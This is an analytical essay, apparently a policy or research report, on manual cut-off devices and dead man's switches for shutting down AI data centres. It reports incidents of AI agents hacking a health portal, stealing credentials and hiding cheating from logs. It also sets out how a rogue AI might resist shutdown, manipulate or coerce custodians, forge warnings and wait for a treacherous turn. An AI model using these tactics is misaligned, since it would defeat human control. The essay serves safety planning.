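OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency that runs Medicare, and then emailed an address for tips from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, three months after the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had not detected the break-in, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better.

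Neither case was an emergency that would have justified using the devices. The Medicare agent saw aggregate statistics and file names, which would not be reason enough to shut down a data centre. People would presumably have acted faster if they had believed lives were at stake. OpenAI's monitoring has also improved. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language article in The Insider, reports that a monitoring model caught a research model contacting an outside chatbot during training in September.

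However, these agents made little effort to stay hidden. Some of OpenAI's models did try to erase or alter their message logs to conceal cheating, but the plan appeared openly in their written reasoning. An AI that kept such plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch.

OpenAI has since shortened the steps it controls. It says its 30-minute limit for showing that an alarm is false applies to flags from the monitoring of its models. If responders had applied the same limit to the security alert of 19 July, they would have paused the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

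In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that must authorise each research job before a model can produce output for it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the instruction, and that OpenAI has published no figures on false alerts. A hand-operated device would hardly be faster. It would be useful mainly if an AI had disabled or taken over the remote system, which is conceivable for agents that have already stolen credentials from a monitoring tool.

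### Getting a warning to the custodians

The cut-off device has no data connection, but its custodians need to hear from the outside world. Most telephone calls, emails and text messages now travel over computer networks, where a rogue AI might block them or send false ones. It could also imitate the voice of someone the custodians know.

Facebook had a milder form of this problem on 4 October 2021, without any attacker. Facebook (2021) explains that a command meant to measure the spare capacity of its internal network instead disconnected all its data centres. A bug stopped the program that checks such commands from blocking it. Engineers could not reach the data centres remotely because the normal network and the backup were both down, and many of their diagnostic tools had stopped working.

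Facebook sent people to its data centres, where they needed extra time to get through security. The equipment inside was designed to be difficult to modify, even for someone with physical access. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that staff also lost email and internal messaging, and that some could not enter their offices because their digital badges had stopped working. Communications of the ACM cites press reports that engineers could not get into the data centres at all. Facebook's own account, which is probably more reliable on this point, describes access as slow but possible. The outage began late in the morning, US Eastern time, and lasted until the evening.

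Custodians would therefore need to be on the site already, or to have mechanical keys to every door between them and the device. This conflicts with protecting the device from tampering, because barriers that keep intruders out can also slow custodians down. Facebook considered its slow recovery an acceptable tradeoff for better everyday security. That tradeoff is harder to accept for a device whose only purpose is to work in an emergency. Practice helps with both problems. Facebook regularly rehearsed losing a data centre or a whole region, and credits these drills with a smooth restart, but it had never rehearsed losing its entire network.

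Electricity workers in Ukraine had more success with manual equipment in a real attack. On 23 December 2015, hackers took over operators' computers at three regional distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also flooded a call centre with fake calls and damaged the devices that linked control rooms to substations. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

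This is good evidence that people can operate large electrical equipment on site while an attacker controls the software. But the crews had an easier decision than custodians would. Everyone could see that the power was off, and nobody objected to restoring it. Custodians at a data centre might see nothing unusual and be asked to interrupt a service that seemed to be working.

The more sites there are, the harder it is to warn them all. If each radio or telephone call takes two minutes, including a check that the caller is genuine, one coordinator would need almost 17 hours to warn 500 sites. If everyone who has been warned keeps calling new sites, the number of people informed doubles every two minutes, and the last site receives the warning after nine rounds, or 18 minutes. But a failed call also cuts off the sites further down the chain. If 5% of calls fail and nobody tries again, about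 a fifth of the sites never receive the warning.

A radio broadcast avoids this by reaching every site at once, but so would a convincing forgery. Codes on paper would make forgery much harder. American nuclear missile crews check their orders against sealed codes kept in a safe. Similarly, each group of custodians could keep a random ten-digit number in a sealed envelope, with the coordinators holding the only other copy. Someone who made one guess at each of the 500 sites would have a 1 in 20 million chance of fooling at least one. Everyone would have to keep the number off computers, and the custodians would need a new one after each use.

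A correct code shows custodians that the sender has the code, but not that the sender is right or hasn't been deceived. An AI could also block a warning by jamming a radio frequency or disabling a transmitter, and codes can't prevent this. Custodians therefore need a way to distinguish a blocked warning from the absence of one, such as a coded message sent every day at a fixed time.

### False alarms

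The rarer real emergencies are, the more likely any given warning is to be false. For illustration, suppose that an emergency occurs in one year in 1,000. The warning system detects 95% of emergencies, but also sounds falsely in 1% of the years without one. The probability that a warning is real is then:

*P*(real | warning) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.087

Even though the system rarely misses an emergency and rarely sounds without one, custodians would receive about ten false warnings and one real one over 1,000 years, so about 9% of warnings would be real. This share depends heavily on how often emergencies occur, which nobody knows. If one occurred every 100 years, about half of the warnings would be real.

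It can still make sense to act on a warning that is probably false. If there were one emergency in 1,000 years, always obeying warnings would cause about 10.5 needless shutdowns for each useful one. This would be worthwhile if failing to stop an emergency did more than 10.5 times as much harm as a needless shutdown. A threat to human survival would clearly do that much harm, but custodians who had already experienced two false alarms might not agree that they should obey.

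Most custodians would never have received a warning. Under the same assumptions, a custodian who served for 30 years would have a 72% chance of retiring without one. Custodians would have to guard a handle they must not touch, and then perhaps one day use it without hesitation. Drills could keep them in practice, but if they can always recognise a drill, it tests only whether they know the procedure, not whether they would carry it out.

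Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, faced such a decision on 26 September 1983. He was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow when satellite data indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and radar on the ground had not confirmed the launches. He was right; the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

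People often cite Petrov as a reason to keep a human in charge of dangerous decisions. His example strongly supports this as a protection against false alarms, but it is less reassuring for a device that must work when the warning is real. Petrov doubted the warning because the signs were odd and the system was new. The first signs of a rogue AI would probably be odd too, so a custodian who reasoned as he did might not use the device in an actual emergency.

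Requiring confirmation from a second warning system, as Petrov wanted from radar, may work better than asking custodians to be more trusting or more sceptical. Suppose that two systems with the error rates above work independently, and the coordinators order a shutdown only when both sound an alarm. About 90% of such orders would be justified, compared with 9% for one system. However, the two systems together would miss almost 10% of emergencies instead of 5%, and waiting for the slower one would add to the delay. It is also hard to make the systems independent if both read logs that the AI can alter.

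### How many custodians should have to agree

Each site in the test case has five custodians, who could follow different rules about how many of them must agree before the device works. Suppose that each one fails to act in 20% of real emergencies and acts wrongly in 1% of false alarms, independently of the others. If the rule requires *k* of the five, the site misses an emergency whenever fewer than *k* of them act:

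*P*(miss) = Σ C(5, *i*) × 0.8^*i* × 0.2^(5 − *i*), for *i* from 0 to *k* − 1

Here C(5, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of five. The chance of a wrong shutdown is the chance that at least *k* custodians act, calculated the same way but with 0.01 and 0.99 in place of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Custodians who must act | Chance of missing an emergency | Chance of a wrong shutdown in a false alarm | Average number of 500 sites left on in an emergency |
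|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.03% | 4.9% | 0.2 |
| Any two | 0.7% | 0.1% | 3 |
| Any three | 5.8% | 0.001% | 29 |
| All five | 67% | Almost zero | 336 |

Requiring all five people to act would make the devices nearly useless, because anyone who was absent or had doubts could prevent a shutdown. Letting any one of them act makes the devices very reliable in an emergency, but a false alarm sent to all 500 sites would shut down about 25 of them. Requiring three of the five almost never causes a mistaken shutdown, but it leaves more sites running in an emergency than most of the equipment faults discussed earlier would.

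Militaries have long preferred to prevent wrong action. Under the two-person rule, nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. In an American missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also requires a second crew in another centre to do the same. Such a rule would have stopped the technician who acted alone in shutting down the California grid's data centre in 2007.

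A needless nuclear launch is far worse than a needless power cut, so custodians of cut-off devices should accept a higher risk of acting needlessly than missile crews do. Under the assumptions above, a site with two custodians who must both act would fail to shut down in 36% of emergencies. With five custodians, any two of whom can act, the failure rate would be less than 1%, and no one could pull the handle alone. That seems the best compromise here, although different error rates could favour another rule.

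A plan that needs every site to shut down would probably fail if each site required more than one custodian to act. Even with flawless equipment, the chance that all 500 sites would shut down is about 3% if any two custodians had to act at each site, and practically zero if any three did. Letting any one custodian act would raise the chance to 85%.

Electricians could build a rule such as "any two of five keys" out of switches, without software. They could use a shunt trip, which opens a circuit breaker when its control circuit is completed. That circuit would have ten parallel branches, one for each pair of custodians, with the pair's two key-operated contacts in series. Turning any two keys would complete one branch and open the breaker.

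Staffing is a bigger problem. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. With five custodians, as in the test case, only one would be on site at a time. If shutdown required two people, the custodian on duty would have to wait for a colleague to arrive from home, possibly during a communications failure. Keeping two on duty at all times would take about ten custodians per site, or 5,000 in all. Existing data centre staff could fill some of these posts, but they would answer to an employer with an interest in keeping the machines on.

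All these figures assume that the custodians make mistakes independently. Five people who get the same false message, see the same misleading display or trust the same expert are likely to make the same mistake, and a rogue AI would have good reason to try to persuade them all at once. Suppose a forged all-clear convinces everyone at the site in 5% of emergencies. The chance of missing an emergency under the any-one rule would then rise from 0.03% to about 5%, and adding more custodians would not lower it.

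A forged warning that convinces all five custodians could likewise cause a wrong shutdown, even under a rule requiring all five to agree. Custodians would be harder to deceive together if they had different employers and separate sources of information. For example, one could answer to the data centre's owner and another to a public authority. This separation would also make them slower to agree.

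### When a machine should decide

Automatic shutdown would remove most of these delays. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents suited to automatic shutdown from those that call for a deliberate human decision. In what he calls accidental loss of control, no AI is trying to defeat its operators. For instance, many AI systems might react to one another faster than people can follow and exhaust a shared resource. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for such cases, which are automatic measures that people set up in advance and can quickly reset. Similarly, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safety limits.

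In adversarial loss of control, an AI intentionally undermines human control and adapts to what people do. For this case, Gruetzemacher prefers escalation, a series of increasingly severe measures that people authorise at higher and higher levels. Each measure stays in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. A quick reset would be dangerous because it might let the AI start again.

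Gruetzemacher divides the measures into three classes by severity. The mildest includes disruption of up to a single data centre, so operating one handle would fall into it. The middle one includes shutting down many data centres, and the most severe covers emergency shutdowns of power and other critical infrastructure. He considers automatic circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for the most severe class, because a false alarm could cut off medical care, food and water for a great many people.

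The scheme's weakness is that people may not know which kind of incident they face. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, not overthrow their operators, yet they got around controls, shared stolen credentials and regained access after OpenAI had removed it, much as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, though he acknowledges that both are crucial and that some incidents may unfold faster than people can decide.

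His distinction is still useful for dividing the custodians' authority. A shutdown of one hall is limited and fairly easy to reverse, so it could happen automatically or at the discretion of the two custodians on duty. A worldwide shutdown should require an explicit order from whoever has the legal authority to give it. A single site could then react to an obvious danger within minutes, and a false alarm there would not spread to the other 499.

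### Dead man's switches

A dead man's switch, unlike a handle, would still work if the custodians were dead, locked out or unable to receive orders. The mechanical timer that a LessWrong contributor proposed also would not need to detect a rogue AI. In one of the contributor's examples, someone has to reset it at least once a week.

The interval between resets determines how quickly the switch acts and how often it acts by mistake. The figures below are calculated assuming that people miss one reset in 10,000 through carelessness, and that an emergency that stops them from resetting the timer begins at a random moment.

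| Interval between resets | Average wait before the power goes off | Accidental shutdowns per year at 500 sites |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.5 days | 3 |
| One day | 12 hours | 18 |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 438 |

A timer that someone must reset every week would rarely cause accidental shutdowns but might give an AI several days to spread. An hourly timer would act faster but cause more than one accidental shutdown a day worldwide. Companies would soon look for a way to automate the resets, which would defeat the purpose of requiring a person to do them.

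The timer also does little against an AI that nobody has noticed. During the nearly eight weeks between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's record of it, custodians would have reset a weekly timer seven times without suspecting anything. A stricter version could require them to inspect the system before each reset, but then they would again have to detect the problem, which the timer was meant to avoid.

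One commenter on the proposal pointed out that the switch affects only machines connected to it, so people would have to keep the AI from copying itself elsewhere or persuading someone to do so. The commenter argued that anyone who could guarantee that would probably have solved the larger problem of making AI safe and would no longer need the switch. This argument goes too far, since good security might contain an AI for a while without making it trustworthy, and a backup is useful during that time. The contributor replied that losing a large part of its chips would weaken an AI at once, and conceded that a powerful superintelligence could get around the switch, which was meant to stop less capable AIs developed earlier.

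Another commenter worried that a custodian could blackmail an AI that valued its own survival by threatening to let the timer run out. Requiring several people to take part would make this harder, because any of them could report the others.

A dead man's switch has one advantage over a handle when communications are under attack. An AI could protect itself from custodians with handles by blocking the warnings sent to them. But suppose that custodians of a dead man's switch may reset its timer only after receiving a daily coded message from the coordinators. An AI that blocked those messages would shut down its own hardware. To keep running, it would have to forge a valid code, which is much harder than jamming a radio. Gruetzemacher likewise recommends that circuit-breakers disconnect the system if someone compromises them. He also suggests that emergency protocols may have to let people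 act without orders when they cannot reach those in charge.

OpenAI's Control Room already works this way in software. If it fails or an attacker interferes with it, the company's research models cannot produce output until it works again. According to The Insider, in November 2026 this applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI was extending it to the rest. A mistake there interrupts research at one company, but in the worldwide version, a storm, a broken transmitter or a hostile government with a radio jammer could shut down 500 data centres, including those that hospitals and banks rely on.

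Another LessWrong contributor suggested a dead man's switch that would depend on signals from many people around the world. If so many signals stopped that humanity seemed to be dying out, the switch would unplug every AI server and any machine that could train a new AI. A blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, would count the signals, and people and data centres would earn rewards for taking part. The contributor asked why anyone should bother unplugging the AI if everyone is already dead. One possible answer is deterrence, since an AI that wanted to go on existing would have a reason to keep people alive, but only if it knew about the switch and could not disable it.

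A moderator asked how anyone could program an AI to recognise reliably that the switch had been triggered. A purely physical switch would not need the AI to recognise anything, but this switch would still have to count signals over a network. An AI could forge the signals of people who had died, and a large internet outage might look like mass deaths.

A timer that relied only on a site's own five custodians would not depend on the network. It would again need a rule for how many custodians must act, but this time they would be acting to keep the machines running, not to shut them down. If any one custodian could reset the timer, accidental shutdowns would be rare, but the AI could keep the machines running by deceiving or bribing one person. If three had to reset it together, the AI would need to win over three people, but a flu outbreak could leave too few custodians to reset the timer,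 and the data centre would shut down.

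## What an advanced AI could do before the devices are used

An AI that knew about the cut-off devices could prepare for them long before anyone ordered a shutdown. The main theoretical objection to the proposal is that the AI would probably have a reason to do so, whatever its goal.

### Why an AI might resist shutdown

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates the argument with a machine that fetches coffee. Even if the machine doesn't value its own existence, it has a reason to disable its off switch if it understands that it will fail to bring the coffee if someone switches it off on the way. Russell says the same about curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. He expects AI systems to protect their own existence "given more or less any definite objective".

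His argument is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals give reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) names Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom as its most prominent advocates and suggests that self-preservation is its most obvious case. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has objected that machines did not evolve by natural selection and so need not have a drive to survive. However, the coffee machine has a reason to avoid shutdown even without such a drive, because it cannot finish its task once it is shut down.

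*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores an AI whose main goal is to be shut down. Developers would confine it in a weak software enclosure inside a much stronger one, with an off switch between the two. An AI too weak to reach the switch would pursue its second goal, doing useful work, while a dangerously capable one would break out of the weak enclosure and shut itself down.

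Conitzer describes several ways in which giving an AI the goal of being shut off could go wrong. The AI might first create other AIs to make sure that it stayed off, or developers might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner enclosure until the safeguard was useless. His exception shows that self-preservation depends on an AI's goal, but it offers the custodians little reassurance. Someone would have to give the AI this unusual goal reliably, and a rogue AI is by definition one whose developers failed to get the behaviour they intended.

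The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenges the argument more directly in *Instrumental Divergence*, where he uses decision theory to ask what an AI would do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the AI's present desires. But he concludes that the AI would be no more likely than not to choose to promote its own survival.

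In *The Veto Variable*, a theoretical paper on human oversight, Clark (2026) replies that nobody needs to count goals, because an early shutdown makes success less likely for any goal that requires the AI to keep running. He accepts that this shows an incentive to avoid shutdown but not how strong it is. He also excludes goals that an AI could hand over to others or achieve by starting a process that no longer needed it. His reply seems stronger than Gallow's objection for the systems that matter here, because companies don't choose goals at random and increasingly want agents to work on long tasks. An AI that had already started an irreversible process might not resist shutdown, but shutting it down would then do little good.

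According to Conitzer, experiments give the worry some support. In one, game-playing agents avoided dying even though death only returned them to the start.

### The off-switch game

An AI that is unsure what people want may have a reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a simple model of a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, or switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or press the switch.

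For example, suppose that the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is then worth −2 on average:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, an informed human will allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is the best choice because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks. A bolt of lightning would not, because it would stop good and bad actions alike.

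The result depends on how often the human is wrong. Let *g* be the chance that the action is good, and suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth:

10 × *g* × (1 − *e*) − 20 × (1 − *g*) × *e*

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
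|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% (it then switches itself off) |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% (it then bypasses the switch) |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% (it then bypasses the switch) |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% (any error is a reason to bypass the switch) |

A confident robot tolerates very little human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more forgiving model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler does not.

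Developers could make an AI less certain, but in the model, a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The human's decision is also the robot's only source of information in the model about what the human wants. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

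Clark points out that an AI could be certain of its goal and still value oversight if it expected people to catch its mistakes. Whether or not it is certain of its goal, the AI has to believe that the people at the switch usually improve the outcome. The custodians of a cut-off device would find it hard to meet that standard, because they would respond to a warning without seeing what the AI planned to do, and pulling the handle would stop everything in the hall, good or bad.

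The game also assumes that the AI is trying to serve the human, which a rogue AI is not. It gives developers a good reason to build systems that stay unsure about what people want, but it doesn't show that an AI that has already escaped control would leave the devices alone.

### Resisting quietly

An AI with a reason to resist shutdown would still have to choose how. Clark compares four options: complying, making itself indispensable, influencing the people in charge, and removing their power to intervene. The net benefit *R* of resisting rather than complying is:

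*R* = *q* × Δ − *c* − *p* × (*d*′ − *d*)

Here *q* is the chance that the attempt works, and Δ is the expected loss the AI avoids if it does. Making the attempt itself causes a loss of *c*. With probability *p*, the attempt provokes people into intervening, and the AI then loses *d*′ instead of *d*, the loss it already expected from possible intervention.

Suppose an AI's goal is worth 100 to it and it faces a 20% risk of a shutdown that would reduce that value to zero, so *d* is 20. It could attack the devices openly, with a 50% chance of removing the risk and a 50% chance of causing an immediate shutdown. Ignoring the resources the attempt would use, *R* is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 80 = −30, so the AI would do better to comply. Alternatively, it could quietly try to make people more reluctant to shut it down. If this had a 50% chance of halving the risk, a 2% chance of provoking a shutdown, and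 a 48% chance of failing unnoticed and leaving the AI no worse off, *R* would be 0.5 × 10 − 0.02 × 80 = 3.4.

With these invented numbers, the open attack would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 80%, so the AI's first resistance might be to behave well and wait. AI researchers call a sudden change in behaviour after such a period a treacherous turn. The custodians would see nothing unusual beforehand, and a long record of good behaviour might persuade people to remove some devices. But waiting is risky for the AI, because its developers might retrain or replace it before it acts.

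Much of what would make an AI hard to stop could arise without the AI planning it. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Oliver Sourbut separates an AI's motives from the mechanics of stopping it and describes six properties that make a system harder to unplug, any one of which could be enough. The last column of the table applies them to the test case.

| Property | What it means | Effect on the cut-off devices |
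|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | Custodians receive the order too late |
| Imperceptibility | People fail to notice its power or its harmful aims | Nobody gives the order |
| Robustness | It has no single point of failure | Stopping one site changes little |
| Dependence | Other valuable things rely on it | People resist a shutdown |
| Defence | It has weapons, public support or legal protection | Using the handle becomes dangerous or illegal |
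| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows | Copies run where there is no handle |

Engineers already make ordinary software robust and plan for some of their machines to lose power, so a cut-off device has to defeat precautions that companies take for good reasons. Sourbut thinks faster ways of shutting down data centres would help only slightly, at most, against rapidity, and sees no clear remedy for robustness. Imperceptibility is hard to rule out because nobody can guarantee what a system will do by watching its behaviour without understanding how it works inside.

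He expects dependence to cause problems first, and thinks emotional attachment may matter as much as money. People who regard an AI as a friend or partner may oppose switching it off even if no important service relies on it. An AI could encourage this attachment deliberately, but it could also form because the AI is useful and pleasant, as its makers intended. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* proposes that every public service developed by a superintelligence should have a basic version that works without the superintelligence. This would weaken the AI's bargaining position, although companies would have to pay for a second version that they might never use.

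### Persuading the custodians

The custodians are an attractive target because there are so few of them. The test case has 2,500, or about one in 3 million of the world's population. Clark notes that an AI that depended on humanity for electricity and hardware would lose a great deal by destroying humanity, but very little by neutralising the few people who could stop it. He argues that even an AI that valued human welfare might manipulate the custodians, because if it added up everyone's welfare, the harm to 2,500 people would hardly affect the total. This argument does not apply to an AI that treats manipulation as forbidden or counts a loss of control over AI as a harm to everybody.

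The best recent evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June. It reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

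| Persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place. Even so, none of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

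In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had collected money for the same charity for years.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

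These findings are a reason for custodians to avoid long conversations with any AI and to accept orders only through slow channels that carry little information. An unrestricted AI conversation contains an average of 37 factual claims, far more than could fit in a ten-digit code sent by radio. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy go further and would ban all unsupervised communication between a superintelligence and people, especially political leaders.

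The experiments do not show how easily an AI could talk a trained custodian out of obeying an order. The participants were strangers to their partners, had volunteered for online surveys and risked at most £1. The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up survey a median of ten months later, and its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. But an AI could contact custodians repeatedly, and might need to influence them for only an hour.

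The AI might not need to persuade many custodians. If any two of a site's five custodians can operate its device, the AI has to win over at least four to keep that site running. With an independent 10% chance of persuading each custodian, it would keep an average of 0.2 of the 500 sites running. With a 30% chance, it would keep about 15. A single argument or forged message that worked on many custodians at once would keep far more sites running.

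An AI that failed to persuade the devices' custodians could try to coerce them. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy imagine an AI that threatens people's families or finances, and they want protection against blackmail and bribery in place before a superintelligence exists. For custodians, this would mean guarding their families as well as the devices, and letting them report a threat without being punished for any secret the AI had discovered.

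### Whether the devices would deter an AI

Supporters of the devices can reply that an AI which plans ahead will also take the risk of failure into account. The devices might then work as a deterrent without anyone using them. Suppose that complying with people's wishes is worth 10 to the AI, successful defiance is worth 100 and failed defiance is worth 0. If the devices stop a defiant AI with probability *s*, defiance is worth 100 × (1 − *s*) on average. Compliance is the better choice only if:

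100 × (1 − *s*) < 10, so *s* > 0.9

The devices must therefore succeed more than 90% of the time, and the AI must believe that they will. The probability *s* covers everything from noticing the defiance to cutting the power. If noticing it, ordering a shutdown and carrying out the order each succeed 95% of the time, all three succeed only 86% of the time. Deterrence is harder if the AI needs just one surviving copy, because even devices that each worked 99% of the time would almost never shut down all 500 sites.

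People could also make compliance more attractive to the AI. If compliance were worth 50 instead of 10, the devices would need to succeed only half the time. But a threat deters the AI only if it believes it can avoid the punishment by complying. If it expected its developers to delete it next month whatever it did, compliance would be worth almost nothing, and even a small chance of successful defiance would be better.

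Deterrence changes an AI's behaviour but not its goals. If the devices would stop it 95% of the time today, defying people now has only a 5% chance of success, so it complies. Suppose that it expects the devices' success rate to fall to 50% within a year, and that its developers have a 5% chance of replacing it each month. It has a 54% chance of still being there after 12 months, so waiting a year and then defying people has about a 27% chance of success. Custodians would see a year of good behaviour whether or not the AI was planning to defy them later. To remain a deterrent, the devices would have to improve as fast as the AI's ability to get around them.

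*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* is the fullest attempt to make deterrence the basis of safety. Under its proposal, every superintelligence would know that people could destroy it, alone or with all the others, by sending a signal to a component built into every computing device. The proposal combines this threat with rewards, a legal system and pardons for AIs that confess to breaking rules. AIs that cooperated could keep backups in protected "shelters" and return after a general shutdown.

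The shelters are one of the better parts of the plan because they give an AI more reason to comply and reduce the harm a mistaken shutdown would do to it. However, the people running them would have to keep dangerous systems intact and prevent any rogue AI from getting in by pretending to cooperate.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy acknowledge that deterrence requires being credibly able to carry out the threat with acceptable collateral damage. They expect a superintelligence to respond by disabling the switch, creating its own threat against humanity, or moving out of reach. They think the easiest option for it would be to influence public opinion so that people give up the switch voluntarily. The evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues makes such persuasion more plausible than it was in 2021, though persuading someone in a text conversation is much easier than changing a government's policy.

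The plan is least convincing where it most needs to be credible. Its proponents concede that people probably could not reliably detect a superintelligence on devices that lack the special component. They also admit that an AI might not understand the threat, and that if criminals or governments used an AI as a weapon, people would have to deter its users instead.

Deterrence also assumes that the AI has something to lose from a shutdown. The coffee argument supports this assumption, so the incentive that makes an AI resist shutdown also makes the threat effective. The threat would not deter an AI that could achieve its goal before anyone reached the handle. It might provoke an early attack by an AI that expected a shutdown soon and thought its chances would only get worse.

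The 500 handles would be easier to build than this worldwide system and harder to disable from a distance, but they are a cruder threat because pulling one shuts down the well-behaved AIs in a hall along with the rogue one. An AI that could lose its hardware because of what another AI did has less reason to comply. Restarting the well-behaved AIs quickly, with their saved work intact, would partly restore that reason.

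### Secret or public devices

The devices could deter an advanced AI only if it knew about them, but that knowledge would also help it prepare for them. Keeping them secret would give the AI less opportunity to plan around them but would remove the deterrent.

A secret on this scale would be hard to keep. Electricians would have to install the devices, inspectors would have to test them, and the custodians would need training. If each of the 2,500 custodians had a one in 1,000 chance of revealing the secret in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 92%. An AI might also learn of the devices from building plans, purchase records, staff emails or its training data. Governments would also find it hard to reassure one another about devices whose existence they denied.

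Wittkotter and Yampolskiy suggest a compromise for detecting broken rules, in which an AI would know that people had tools for catching it, but not which tools were active or whether they had already caught it. The same approach would suit the cut-off devices. Governments could announce that the devices exist, explain the principle and publish test results, since knowing that a handle exists does not help an AI to move it over a network. They could keep secret the codes, the dates of unannounced drills and the names of the custodians, whom an AI might otherwise try to bribe.

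Governments could also say that some sites had a second, hidden device without revealing which ones. An AI that had disabled the known device could never be sure that it was safe from being shut down. But few people would know about the hidden devices, so few could check that they still worked, and a technician who came across one might disconnect it by mistake.

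## The costs of a shutdown and who may order one

Cutting the power to a data centre would stop any ordinary services there along with the AI, and the people who depend on them may not know where those services run. A shop might rent its online till from a software firm that rents servers from a cloud company, and not know which building the servers are in.

Many more people use the models from elsewhere, and most of them could probably wait a day for an answer. But a business that had replaced its customer service staff with AI agents could not quickly rehire them, and a clinic that used a model to check prescriptions would need a pharmacist to check them instead. Security teams that used AI to look for intruders would lose it while hunting for a rogue AI.

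Organisations can prepare a fallback, such as an earlier version of the same model. This works when a company withdraws one model, but in the test case the earlier version would probably run in the same data centres and stop too. A fallback that survived the shutdown would need hardware outside the 500 sites, and a rogue AI could also run on that hardware. Hospitals and emergency services could avoid this problem by using paper procedures, or small specialised programs on computers too weak to run a dangerous model.

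### What a shutdown might cost

A rough lower limit for the cost comes from the idle hardware. The world's AI chips are equivalent to about 20 million H100s, judging by Epoch AI's estimates. At $30,000 each, they would cost $600 billion. If they last five years, an assumption made for this calculation, each day of use is worth:

$600 billion / (5 × 365) ≈ $330 million

If the 500 sites held all of this hardware, shutting down an average site would waste about $660,000 a day. A large company could therefore absorb the cost of pulling one handle by mistake. A worldwide shutdown would waste $100 million in a little over seven hours, not counting any harm to people who rely on the services.

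Most of this cost would come from leaving the sites idle while people checked them. Suppose that 50 teams of inspectors each took three days to search a site for copies of the AI and clean its drives. They would need 30 days to clear all 500 sites. The average site would stand idle for 16.5 days, and the lost use of the hardware would cost about $5.4 billion. Doubling the number of teams would nearly halve this loss. A government that paid for the devices but trained no inspectors would make every shutdown more expensive, and might feel pressure to restart the machines too soon.

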